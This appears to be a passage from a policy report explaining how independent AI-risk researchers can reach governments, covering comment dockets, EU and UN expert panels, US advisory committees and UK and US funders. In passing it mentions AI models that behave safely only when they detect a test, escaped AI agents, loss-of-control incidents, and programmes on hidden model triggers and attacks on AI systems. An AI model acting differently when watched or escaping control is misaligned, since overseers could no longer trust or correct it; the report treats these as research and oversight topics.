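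The researchers then used an LLM to find every source cited in each remaining comment, and compared its results with a sample that people had labelled. They found 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites. About a fifth were to research articles, nearly as many were to government material, and the remaining 6% were to legal sources.

Tran and colleagues used a statistical model to compare comments of the same length from different kinds of commenter. The model predicts 4.01 citations for a business comment of typical length and 2.40 times as many, or about 9.6, for a university comment of that length.

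| Type of commenter | Citations relative to a business | Predicted citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four types are not statistically reliable, but all four clearly cite more than businesses do, and businesses cite more than individuals do. Universities stand out most for citing research, with about eight times as many articles as businesses in comments of equal length.

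The row for individuals is not a reliable forecast for independent researchers. "Individual" here means anyone who commented without an organisation, and the paper's examples include an animator worried about copyright. Some independent researchers will be in this group, but those who comment through a small company or a sponsoring nonprofit would probably count as a business or as civil society. The row also leaves out all individuals who wrote less than two pages. A person working alone can cite ten good sources, which would be unusual in that group.

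An agency official who works on AI will have seen plenty of preprints and is unlikely to reject a paper just because it is one. Of the citations to research articles whose status Tran and colleagues could establish, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. The raw share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society organisations, but the differences between types disappeared once the researchers allowed for the habits of particular organisations. About 44% of the cited preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Tran and colleagues also mention earlier research which found that preprints' share of citations to research articles in governments' own AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% by 2024.

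Citing one's own work is normal too. More than half of the organisations in the study did so at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. The study found these citations by matching commenters' organisations with authors' organisations, so it can't measure how often people without an organisation cite their own work.

Tran and colleagues use their results to sort commenters into two roles: an "issue advocate" presses for a particular policy, while an "honest broker" brings in evidence that keeps several options open. They class businesses as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers, because the civil society organisations cite more sources of every type. The data are too limited to support this, since a campaign group can cite 30 sources that all support the same law. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment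 favoured or how it used a citation. They also point out that companies can influence policy through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, so a company that cites few sources in its comment does not necessarily have little influence.

The study has other limits. The content of many of the cited websites is unknown and could be anything from a technical report to a company's blog. The researchers kept only the dockets that led to a government publication, so they left out the ones where commenters got nothing. Most importantly, they measured the evidence people supplied but not what officials did with it, partly because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule.

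### Do comments change what agencies do?

Tran and colleagues review the research on how commenters influence agencies, most of which concerns binding rules on subjects other than AI. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than anyone else. Later work with more data, much of it by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses and other wealthy commenters have an outsized effect on final rules.

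Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials in 2024, and the officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But former officials may remember the agency's methods as more reasoned than they were, and they may have valued a comment without changing a rule because of it.

Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that when an agency cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially from well-funded groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive in court, while keeping control of the policy. On this view, the duty to respond is much more likely to get a commenter an answer than a different rule.

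Balla and colleagues found in 2022 that mass comment campaigns had little measurable effect on final rules. This is hard to reconcile with Yackee's finding that the number of comments matters, unless officials treat 50 separately argued letters differently from 5,000 copies of one letter, which seems likely. An independent researcher asked to sign a campaign's standard letter would do better to send a short comment that adds something new.

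All these studies have trouble establishing cause. An agency that does what a company asked may have already planned to, just as NIST might have extended its frameworks whatever the commenters said. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with final rules find weak links at best. They would also miss some influence, such as when a comment persuaded an agency to drop a bad idea before it wrote anything down.

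There is even less evidence about responses to RFIs on AI. A reasonable guess is that a comment with new data has a small chance of affecting guidance and a somewhat better chance of making the author known to the few officials who work on the subject. Marta could write hers in a day or two once the experiment was finished, so those chances may be enough to justify the effort.

### How consultations differ in the UK and the EU

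British government departments often consult the public before they legislate or issue guidance. Once a department decides to consult, the courts expect it to ask while its plans can still change, to give people enough information and time, and to consider their answers conscientiously. Under government guidance, departments should publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay. Commenters can therefore usually find out what the department decided and why, even when no binding rule is involved. US agencies don't have to tell this to people who answer a request for information. Parliamentary committees collect written evidence separately.

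The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, collects views from people inside and outside the EU on a website called Have Your Say. It normally allows 12 weeks for a full public consultation and four weeks for comments on many of the detailed measures that put a law into effect. The Commission publishes the contributions and a summary of them, but unlike a US agency making a rule, it doesn't have to answer each significant objection. Many of its consultations are tick-box questionnaires, so a researcher with a technical result should upload it as a document if the form allows.

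### How officials sort thousands of comments

Officials cannot read 10,000 comments with equal care. They or their contractors usually start by using software to group identical and nearly identical letters, so that someone can read each version once. They then divide the remaining comments by topic or question and pass technical points to staff who understand them.

Governments have begun to use LLMs for part of this work. The UK government's tool, Consult, proposes a list of themes from the responses, officials correct the list, and the tool then assigns each response to the themes. The Scottish Government tried it in 2025 on a consultation about cosmetic procedures that drew more than 2,000 responses. Tran and colleagues also cite a tool other researchers built for EU consultations, which links each point it extracts to a quotation from the response so that a person can check it.

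Sorting comments by theme works well when officials want to know how many people hold an opinion, but it could easily hide a measurement that only one person has made. A tool may file Marta's leak rate under "concerns about security" along with 300 complaints. The tools also miss some citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM that Tran and colleagues used, found about 90% of the sentences that human readers had marked as containing a citation, and only about 81% of the footnotes and references. The researchers had refined their instructions over several rounds, so a rushed agency might do worse.

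Marta can make such mistakes less likely by putting the number of the question she is answering at the top, stating her result in the first paragraph, and citing the source of each claim in the sentence that makes it. She should also send a PDF with text that readers can select and copy. Tran and colleagues had to discard files that their software could not read, and an agency's software might not be able to read a scanned printout either.

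## How do expert advisory panels choose members and take in outside work?

Officials who can't judge a technical claim themselves often ask an advisory panel. Several panels that advise on AI risk let individuals apply, and the EU's panel doesn't require applicants to have an employer. But there are few seats, so an independent researcher is much more likely to get a paper read by a panel than to join one.

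### Who can join the EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and help the national authorities that enforce the Act. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks.

The Commission opened applications in June 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), it wanted 60 people for renewable 24-month terms, with applications due by 14 September. Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants needed a PhD in a relevant area "or equivalent experience", along with professional experience and "proven scientific impact". They also had to show expertise in at least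 one of eight areas, ranging from testing what models can do to measuring the computing power used to train them.

None of this requires belonging to an institution. Applicants only had to send a statement of up to two pages on what they could contribute, a CV of about four pages and a declaration of interests. They could add a statement from a public authority in an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway confirming their expertise. This could help someone who has no employer to vouch for them but has already done useful work for a ministry or regulator.

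"Proven scientific impact" is the hardest requirement to meet. Marta has one good experiment about leaked passwords, and she would struggle to show that it had changed other researchers' work. An independent researcher whose test several companies had adopted as standard would have a strong case, with or without a PhD.

The independence rule can also affect people who work alone. During their term, members can't be employed by or have a contract with a company that provides AI systems or GPAI models, so freelance researchers who are paid to test models for AI companies would have to give up that work. On the declaration form, applicants must also list jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research grants from the previous five years if they came from an organisation with an interest in the panel's field. This includes grants from AI safety funders. The Commission rejects applicants who leave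 the form incomplete, but declaring a grant doesn't automatically disqualify anyone.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, the European Commission pays members only when it has appointed them to carry out a task that the AI Office requested. It also reimburses travel and sometimes living costs. A professor can attend unpaid meetings while drawing a university salary, but somebody living on a one-year grant would have to give up paid time.

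### Nationality, gender and the 60 members

The regulation reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries should have one to three members, but the minimum holds only if a qualified person applies and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is underrepresented.

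These rules make an applicant's chances depend heavily on nationality. A count of the European Commission's published member list gives 49 members from the reserved group of countries and 11 from elsewhere. Every EU country has at least one member. Seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy, have the maximum of three, while 16 have only one. A Latvian applicant competes mainly with other Latvians for the first Latvian seat, while a British or American applicant competes with applicants from everywhere outside the reserved group for at most 12 seats.

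The Commission announced the 60 appointments on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed. It appointed members in a personal capacity, which means they speak for themselves and can't send a colleague in their place. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

According to the Commission, most members work in academia and the others in "organisations linked to the public sector, independent research, or civil society". "Independent research" could describe a person working alone, but many institutes also call themselves independent, so the phrase doesn't show that the Commission picked anyone in Marta's position.

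At least seven panel members have worked at AI safety nonprofits, among them Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences are too slow, and his appointment suggests that the Commission doesn't measure scientific impact by journal papers alone. But these people built their reputations in organisations that specialists already knew, so their appointments are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat an unknown researcher with an equally good paper.

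Applicants who met the criteria but didn't get a seat went onto a reserve list, which lasts as long as the current panel. The Commission looks to that list first when it has to replace a member. Anyone who missed the 2025 call will probably have to wait for the next one, and the current terms run until about mid-2028.

### How the panel warns the AI Office

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a GPAI model. Under the AI Act, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on "systemic risk". If Owen's method showed that a widely used model behaves safely only when it detects a test, that might be grounds for an alert. The pharmacy chatbot that leaks prescriptions to Tomas almost certainly wouldn't be, because the fault is in one company's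 product.

The procedure has six steps.

1. A panel member decides to prepare an alert. Members can do this at any time on their own initiative, but an outsider can't start one.
2. The member drafts the alert with reasons. The Act requires a description of the facts and a contact point at the company that provides the model.
3. The panel votes. At least a simple majority of all members has to agree, which means 31 of 60 when every seat is filled.
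4. The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface. It can correct or withdraw the alert later.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has received the answer.
6. The AI Office either closes the alert or decides to act. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk, and in serious cases to restrict or withdraw the model. Before acting, it has to inform the AI Board, on which the EU's national governments sit.

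If the AI Office acts, a lead expert from the panel, called a rapporteur, and two other members advise the Commission on the measures.

The panel can therefore force a quick decision but can't dictate the outcome. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but not when it closes an alert. A researcher whose finding led to an alert might never learn what happened to it, since alerts aren't listed among the documents the panel's secretariat must publish. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no alerts.

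An alert might need evidence that only the company holds. The rapporteur for a task can ask the Commission to demand it only if a third of the members agree. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the two other members working on the task can see what the company hands over.

The panel can also meet quickly in response to events. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models. The agenda also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and "monitorability", roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Owen's work on whether models detect that they are being tested is directly relevant to monitorability. The Commission's page lists the topics but gives no conclusions.

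Confidentiality makes it hard for an outsider to follow such discussions. Members sign a declaration that they won't reveal confidential information from their work on the panel, and EU law binds them to professional secrecy even after they leave. A member can read Owen's paper and ask him questions, but may be unable to tell him whether the panel is investigating the model he tested.

The one public way for outsiders to contribute is to give evidence at a hearing. The chair can have the secretariat organise one if at least three members ask. The secretariat must publish a list of who took part and the hearing's conclusions. Owen can't demand a hearing, but he can suggest one to three members who work on evaluation.

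National regulators can also ask the panel for help. A researcher with evidence about a product sold in one EU country may find that country's regulator easier to reach than officials in Brussels.

### Other international bodies

The AI Act also provides for an Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the forum's members come from academia, civil society and industry, including small companies and startups. Standards bodies and the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and fundamental rights have permanent seats.

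The scientific panel concentrates on GPAI models and their risks, while the Forum advises on technical standards and problems with implementing the law. Ruth's proposal that companies report escaped AI agents within 72 hours suits the Forum better, because its members include company representatives who can discuss the cost and burden of reporting. She would do best to approach a civil society group that already has a seat on the Forum.

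The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and no power over companies. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects each year without recommending particular policies. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation. The limit on affiliations doesn't affect unaffiliated researchers, but more than 2,600 people applied, so fewer than one in 60 got a seat.

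The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate the members of its main advisory group. There is no open competition for places, and a government is unlikely to nominate a researcher it has never heard of. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, leads a separate team of writers. Specialists from universities, companies and civil society review drafts by invitation.

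The report is more open in what it cites. For the first edition, in January 2025, the writers looked beyond peer-reviewed papers because so much of the relevant work was recent. They wanted sources that made an original contribution, engaged with earlier research, described their methods and limitations, and discussed objections in good faith. An independent researcher can meet all of those standards, but the writers also looked for work that had influenced other scientists, which is much harder for a newcomer with a new paper.

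Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel. Because of such overlaps, a paper that impresses one well-connected specialist can reach several bodies, but all of them may miss work that those specialists never see.

### Advisory committees in the United States

US law gives outsiders more rights. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most advisory groups that a president or agency sets up with members from outside the federal government. Each committee must have a written charter and members with a fair balance of views. It normally has to announce its meetings in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead and hold them in public. Anyone can attend, send the committee a written statement and ask to see its papers and minutes. Some committees also let the public speak.

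A committee doesn't have to answer the statements it receives. It can also close meetings that deal with classified material or trade secrets, and leave much of the drafting to a subcommittee that meets in private. So the Act gives Ruth the right to submit her 72-hour proposal to a committee, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will discuss it. She can search for a suitable committee in the General Services Administration's public database.

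The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private nonprofit, advise the government under a separate part of the Act. An agency or Congress usually pays for a study, and the Academies appoint a committee of unpaid volunteers to write it. Staff search widely for candidates and often accept suggestions from the public. The Academies then post the proposed members' names and short biographies and allow 20 days for comments.

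Those 20 days are an unusual chance to point out missing expertise before a committee begins work. If the Academies proposed a committee on the security of AI agents and none of its members had ever attacked an agent, Marta could say so. She would be more persuasive if she suggested two people, other than herself, who had that experience.

Once a study begins, the committee gathers evidence in open meetings, where it may invite outsiders to speak. It also accepts written material and puts it in a file the public can inspect. The members deliberate in private, and outside experts review the draft before publication. These studies often take more than a year, so they suit ideas that won't go out of date quickly.

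The president's science council, formally the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has members from outside government and comes under the 1972 Act. It is working on a study that matters a great deal to people who research AI risk. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the new White House task force on AI agreed in October to commission a report from the council on three subjects:

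- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, leads the council. It will draw on experts including Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, so it doesn't seem to be looking for little-known researchers. But if the council discusses the study at a full meeting, it should normally have to announce the date and accept written statements from anyone.

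### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that commissioned the study, on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

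The Force has 120 days to do its work, according to Gold, starting from 15 October, when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force must then give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

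The Super Intelligence Force can recommend rules but can't make them. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no authority from Congress. Its members could still act through the agencies they run. Andrew Ferguson, for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission.

Clayton described the Force's structure after the first meeting, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads a committee on reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office, leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September.

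Ruth's proposal belongs with Michael's committee, which is working on how AI companies should warn the government about breaches and other problems. The charter also calls for the Force to examine whether the law should require such warnings, according to Hindustan Times, so the proposal is timely. But the first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Kupor also told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that it would be a mistake to regulate as if knowledge about AI were standing still. Ruth might therefore do better to present 72 hours as a starting point that a regulator could change than as a number to fix in law.

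It isn't clear how she would reach the committee. Press coverage up to early November mentions no form, email address, docket or call for evidence through which the public can send the Force its ideas. Trump promised that the Force would reach out to people, which leaves the Force to choose whom to contact. Kupor told Curi that he would start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and that the Force would stay in close touch with AI companies. In its November statement to the Associated Press, the White House pointed to the Force and the science council's study but, as reported, didn't invite contributions.

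The 1972 Act may not help either, because it exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. Hindustan Times lists Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants in the Force. But in a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outside participants bring an officials' group under the Act only if they have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the Force can probably meet in private and ignore written statements.

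The groups Trump named are therefore the most practical route before February. Ruth could offer a one-page summary to a consumer organisation, an electricity trade association or a church body with a policy office in Washington, and ask whether it expects to speak to the Force. Kupor said the Force wasn't trying to write a "Ph.D. dissertation", so a page is about the right length. Ruth could also send a statement on model control and accountability to the science council, which does come under the Act.

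### Getting work in without a seat

A panel can cite a paper whose author it has never met, but someone drafting the report has to know the paper exists, and often the surest way is to tell them. The *International AI Safety Report* names its writers, so an independent researcher with a paper on evaluation can look up who has worked on that topic and send that person a short email with the main result and a link. The email should arrive while the report is still being drafted. The paper should have a stable web address and a section on its limitations, because a writer who has to defend every citation to reviewers will prefer a source that states its weak points.

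Besides citing Owen's work, a member of the EU's panel who takes it up can ask colleagues to support a hearing or begin drafting an alert. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish members' CVs and declarations of interest, so Owen can find the few who know his subject and check whether they have ties to the company whose model he tested. Writing to one of them is better than writing to all 60 members. Members can't delegate their responsibilities, so anyone who relies on his method has to be satisfied that it works. Owen should therefore include the code and offer to help run it on another model.

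Researchers can submit written statements without having any contacts. This option suits Ruth best because her rule doesn't depend on a technical result that a panel would have to check. She can structure her statement like a comment to an agency and attach her study of 40 past incidents. If she sends it a week or two before a meeting, staff have time to pass it to the members. The statement also becomes part of the committee's public papers, where a journalist or congressional aide may find it even if the committee doesn't act on it.

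## Which government research bodies test or fund proposals from outsiders?

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) have invited independent researchers to apply for funding. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, pay civilians to do research, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly offers outside organisations unpaid collaboration. ARIA has the fewest requirements for applicants without an institution. All five employ specialists who can follow a technical argument, which few legislators' offices do.

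### How a funding review vets an idea

Most funders review proposals in stages so that they don't have to find competent people to read hundreds of full ones. UK AISI's largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. UK AISI's *How to apply* sets out the plan for the scheme's first round, in 2025.

1. UK AISI published a call with its research priorities, its rules on who could apply and a deadline of 10 September.
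2. Applicants sent an expression of interest, which is a short outline with a rough budget. UK AISI checked that they were eligible and then judged the outlines.
3. Each shortlisted applicant had about four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", a specialist assigned by UK AISI.
4. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Other organisations contributing money could also score them by their own criteria.
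5. Successful applicants signed a funding agreement, which required them to report on milestones and send a final report.

To pass review, a project had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something people could use, and its team had to be able to deliver it, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). These criteria cover most of what an official would want to know about an idea, but not whether it is correct, because the research hasn't been done yet. If UK AISI paid Owen to try his method for spotting test-aware models on ten new models, he could cite the grant as evidence that specialists thought his plan sensible, but not that the method works.

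UK AISI gave unsuccessful applicants for funding no individual feedback, so most applicants learned very little from being turned down. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. About seven in eight applicants therefore failed at the outline stage, whereas about six in ten of those shortlisted, who had weeks of advice from a sponsor, got money.

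The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, so reviewers can't have spent long on each outline. Applicants rejected at that stage don't know whether a reviewer found an error, thought the topic didn't fit or read too fast. UK AISI lets them submit a revised proposal in a later round, but not an exact copy. They still need someone else to check the idea.

### UK AISI's grants

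UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and tests frontier models for the British government. It has run three grant schemes for outside researchers.

| Scheme | Can someone apply without an institution? | Size of grant | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, 2024 | No, applicants need a host that can receive the money | Up to £200,000 | 20 projects | Closed |
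| Challenge Fund, 2025 | No, applicants need an academic, research or nonprofit body | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million in total | Applicants should ask whether it is still open |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Yes, but a host usually receives the money | £50,000 to £1 million | More than 800 applications, 60 awards | Closed |

For its Systemic Safety Grants, which dealt with AI's effects on things like hospitals and power grids, AISI accepted businesses and civil society organisations as hosts as readily as universities. The Challenge Fund has stricter affiliation rules, but its process is quick. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants hear back about their outline within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks on the full application and get a decision within another four weeks. UK AISI still described the fund on its website in May 2026, but the dates given were from 2025.

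The Alignment Project's rules for independent researchers seem to contradict each other. UK AISI says in its clarifications that a lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant, which excludes most PhD students. But at a webinar it said that unaffiliated researchers were welcome to apply and would usually be paired with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. Owen could therefore have sent an outline on his own, but if shortlisted he would probably have needed a host, and perhaps an employment contract with it.

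He could also have joined someone else's application. Collaborators don't need an affiliation and can be individual consultants, whom the host pays out of the grant. This is probably easier for a researcher who has one useful skill and doesn't want to manage a budget.

UK AISI normally pays grants monthly in arrears and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, but someone living on savings may not be able to wait. The grant covers salaries, computing and travel, but not lobbying. It also excludes training, because UK AISI expects the team to have the necessary skills already. UK AISI also warned career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field.

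The published results don't show how independent researchers did. UK AISI counted 466 institutions in 42 countries among the applicants but gave no figure for applicants without an institution. The awards went to projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Total funding was £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, which is a lot for one person to spend well. The three projects UK AISI described came from a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, from professors at Yale and MIT, and from Stanford. UK AISI may have picked famous names for publicity, but an unknown applicant clearly faced strong competition.

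Researchers with grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor, which gives them regular contact with the government and means at least one specialist at UK AISI follows their work closely. UK AISI tells Challenge Fund applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing" and support its technical advice on policy. UK AISI doesn't promise to use the results, but a sponsor who has followed a project for a year can explain it to colleagues far better than someone who has just found the paper.

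An independent researcher can't count on another round of the Alignment Project soon. DSIT said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* had a notice that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expected to run "further academic grant programs". If it means "academic" literally, researchers without an institution would need a host. It would help to start looking before the next call appears, because a few weeks may not be enough to find one.

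### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

ARIA is a public body that the British government set up in 2023 to fund research that other funders might think too speculative. It accepts proposals from individuals, including people with no organisation, and tells applicants that it cares more about their idea and motivation than about their CV. The main restriction is that applicants must, with rare exceptions, be based in the UK or do more than half of the project there.

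ARIA funds both large programmes and smaller, separate projects called "opportunity seeds". A programme costs £10 million to £100 million, and its director chooses projects that contribute to one goal, according to ARIA's *Rolling Opportunity Seed Funding* (2025). An opportunity seed has a budget of up to £500,000 and fewer requirements, so it suits one person or a small team much better.

ARIA made two calls for seed proposals in 2026 that were relevant to AI risk. In March, *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026) invited proposals in four subjects, including Mathematics for Safe AI. ARIA called this an experiment and left the call open instead of setting a single deadline. From 22 June to 27 July, it also sought proposals on extending the tools that let strangers trust each other online, such as encryption, to machines that act in the physical world. It expected to fund about ten proposals,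 according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

On 7 October 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* also marked funding as open for two of the agency's larger programmes. Safeguarded AI seeks mathematical assurance that an AI system will behave safely, and Scaling Trust works on letting AI agents deal with one another securely. Funding may be open for only part of a programme, so applicants should read the current call before writing a proposal.

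ARIA asks for "solicited" applications, so an idea has to fit a call it has already published. Owen's method might fit Mathematics for Safe AI if he recast it as a question about what a developer can prove about a model's behaviour. Ruth's 72-hour reporting rule wouldn't fit, because ARIA funds science and technology.

An ARIA grant is also a weaker link to policy than one from UK AISI. ARIA's programme directors try to make a technology work, and ministers don't rely on them for advice about regulating AI. Researchers with ARIA grants will probably have to take their results to officials without much help.

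### Working with CAISI

CAISI can work with an outside organisation through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under a CRADA, a US government laboratory and a partner share staff, equipment or data for a joint project. The partner can contribute money, but the laboratory can't pay the partner. CAISI's predecessor used similar agreements in 2024 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

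An outsider who doesn't own a frontier model is more likely to get involved through NIST's AI consortium, where organisations work together on measurement and guidelines. NIST says the version it set up in 2023 had more than 280 member organisations. In May 2026 NIST changed the consortium's scope and invited new members. It is now also called the NIST SI Consortium.

According to ExecutiveGov, an organisation applies by sending a letter of interest with its address, a contact person and the role it could play. NIST screens every applicant and welcomes organisations from outside the United States. Accepted organisations sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), or another agreement if the law doesn't allow them to sign a CRADA. NIST planned to start reviewing letters in June 2026, so anyone applying now may want to ask first whether it is still taking members.

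The invitation is for organisations, so Owen couldn't join as an individual. He could apply through his own small company, but NIST would have to agree that it had relevant technical capabilities. A nonprofit that is already a member might also let him take part on its behalf.

Membership is more useful for reaching policymakers than for getting work vetted. NIST accepts qualified organisations on a first-come, first-served basis, without ranking their research, so membership is little evidence that someone's work is good. But members can comment on official guidance before it is made public, as some did on the October 2026 practices for AI incidents. Those members belonged to Task Group 8, which works on what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, according to ExecutiveGov. Ruth's proposal is about the same incidents, and as a member of that group she could have commented while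 the text was still being drafted. The article doesn't report what the group changed, so it is unknown how much this access helps.

Other groups work on chemical and biological security and on standard templates for documenting models and tests. These groups suit people who can give time every month. Somebody with a single finding would do better to send it to CAISI's staff or wait for a suitable request for comments.

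In July 2026 NIST also launched a programme that tests models on sequestered data, which developers can't have trained on because they haven't seen it. Marta could ask whether NIST would want her 500 emails, which could serve this purpose. She would have to ask before attaching them to a public comment, because developers could train on them once they were public.

### DARPA and IARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the intelligence agencies. DARPA has no laboratories of its own and gives most of its money to companies and universities through contracts, grants and similar agreements. Outside researchers remain civilians and work from their own offices. Most of the programme managers who choose projects are also civilians, serving terms of a few years.

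Both agencies invite proposals through broad agency announcements (BAAs), which describe problems an agency wants solved and let applicants propose their own solutions. Some BAAs recruit teams for one programme and close within a couple of months. Others cover the interests of a whole DARPA office, usually stay open for about a year and accept ideas that don't fit any existing programme. These office-wide calls are the best place for an independent researcher with an unusual idea to start.

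The usual steps are these.

1. The applicant registers on SAM.gov, the US government's free database of organisations it does business with, and receives an identification number. One person can register as a sole proprietor. It can take several weeks, and companies that charge for registration are selling something the government gives away.
2. The applicant reads the BAA, finds the programme manager who covers the subject and sends a short email asking whether the idea is of interest.
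3. The applicant submits an abstract of a few pages. DARPA normally replies that it encourages or discourages a full proposal, and gives reasons if it discourages one. The applicant can submit the full proposal anyway.
4. The full proposal explains the technical plan, the people, the schedule and the cost.
5. Government reviewers, sometimes with outside help, judge each proposal against the criteria in the BAA. These are usually scientific merit, value to the agency's mission and whether the costs are realistic.
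6. If the agency selects the proposal and has the money, a contracting officer negotiates the agreement.

DARPA is a better source of criticism than UK AISI for someone whose idea is rejected early, because DARPA responds to abstracts. Owen would spend a few days writing one and might get back a paragraph explaining why a specialist doubts his method. The reply may be as brief as "we already fund something similar," in which case he won't learn whether he is right, but he will know whose papers to read.

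The later steps are harder for one person. The government expects anyone with a contract that reimburses costs to have an accounting system that can track every hour and purchase, which most individuals don't have. A fixed-price agreement with payments for milestones avoids much of this accounting. Many small participants instead join a larger team as a subcontractor or consultant. DARPA and IARPA hold "proposers' days" before many programmes begin, partly to help people find teammates.

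Several recent DARPA and IARPA programmes deal with problems that AI safety researchers also study. DARPA's AI Quantified looks for mathematical ways to predict what an AI system can reliably do. Its SABER programme recruits people to attack the kinds of AI systems soldiers use, to find out how easily an enemy could fool those systems. IARPA's TrojAI developed ways to detect hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and its BENGAL programme has studied flaws in large language models, such as leaking sensitive information. Marta and Owen would both find technical readers there. But these programmes choose their teams at the start, so a newcomer usually has to wait for the next programme, persuade an existing team to take them on, or apply through an office-wide call.

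DARPA also runs prize competitions, which can be simpler for outsiders. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in software. Teams could enter its open track without winning a contract first. Competitions like this are judged by score, whether the entrant is one person or a company.

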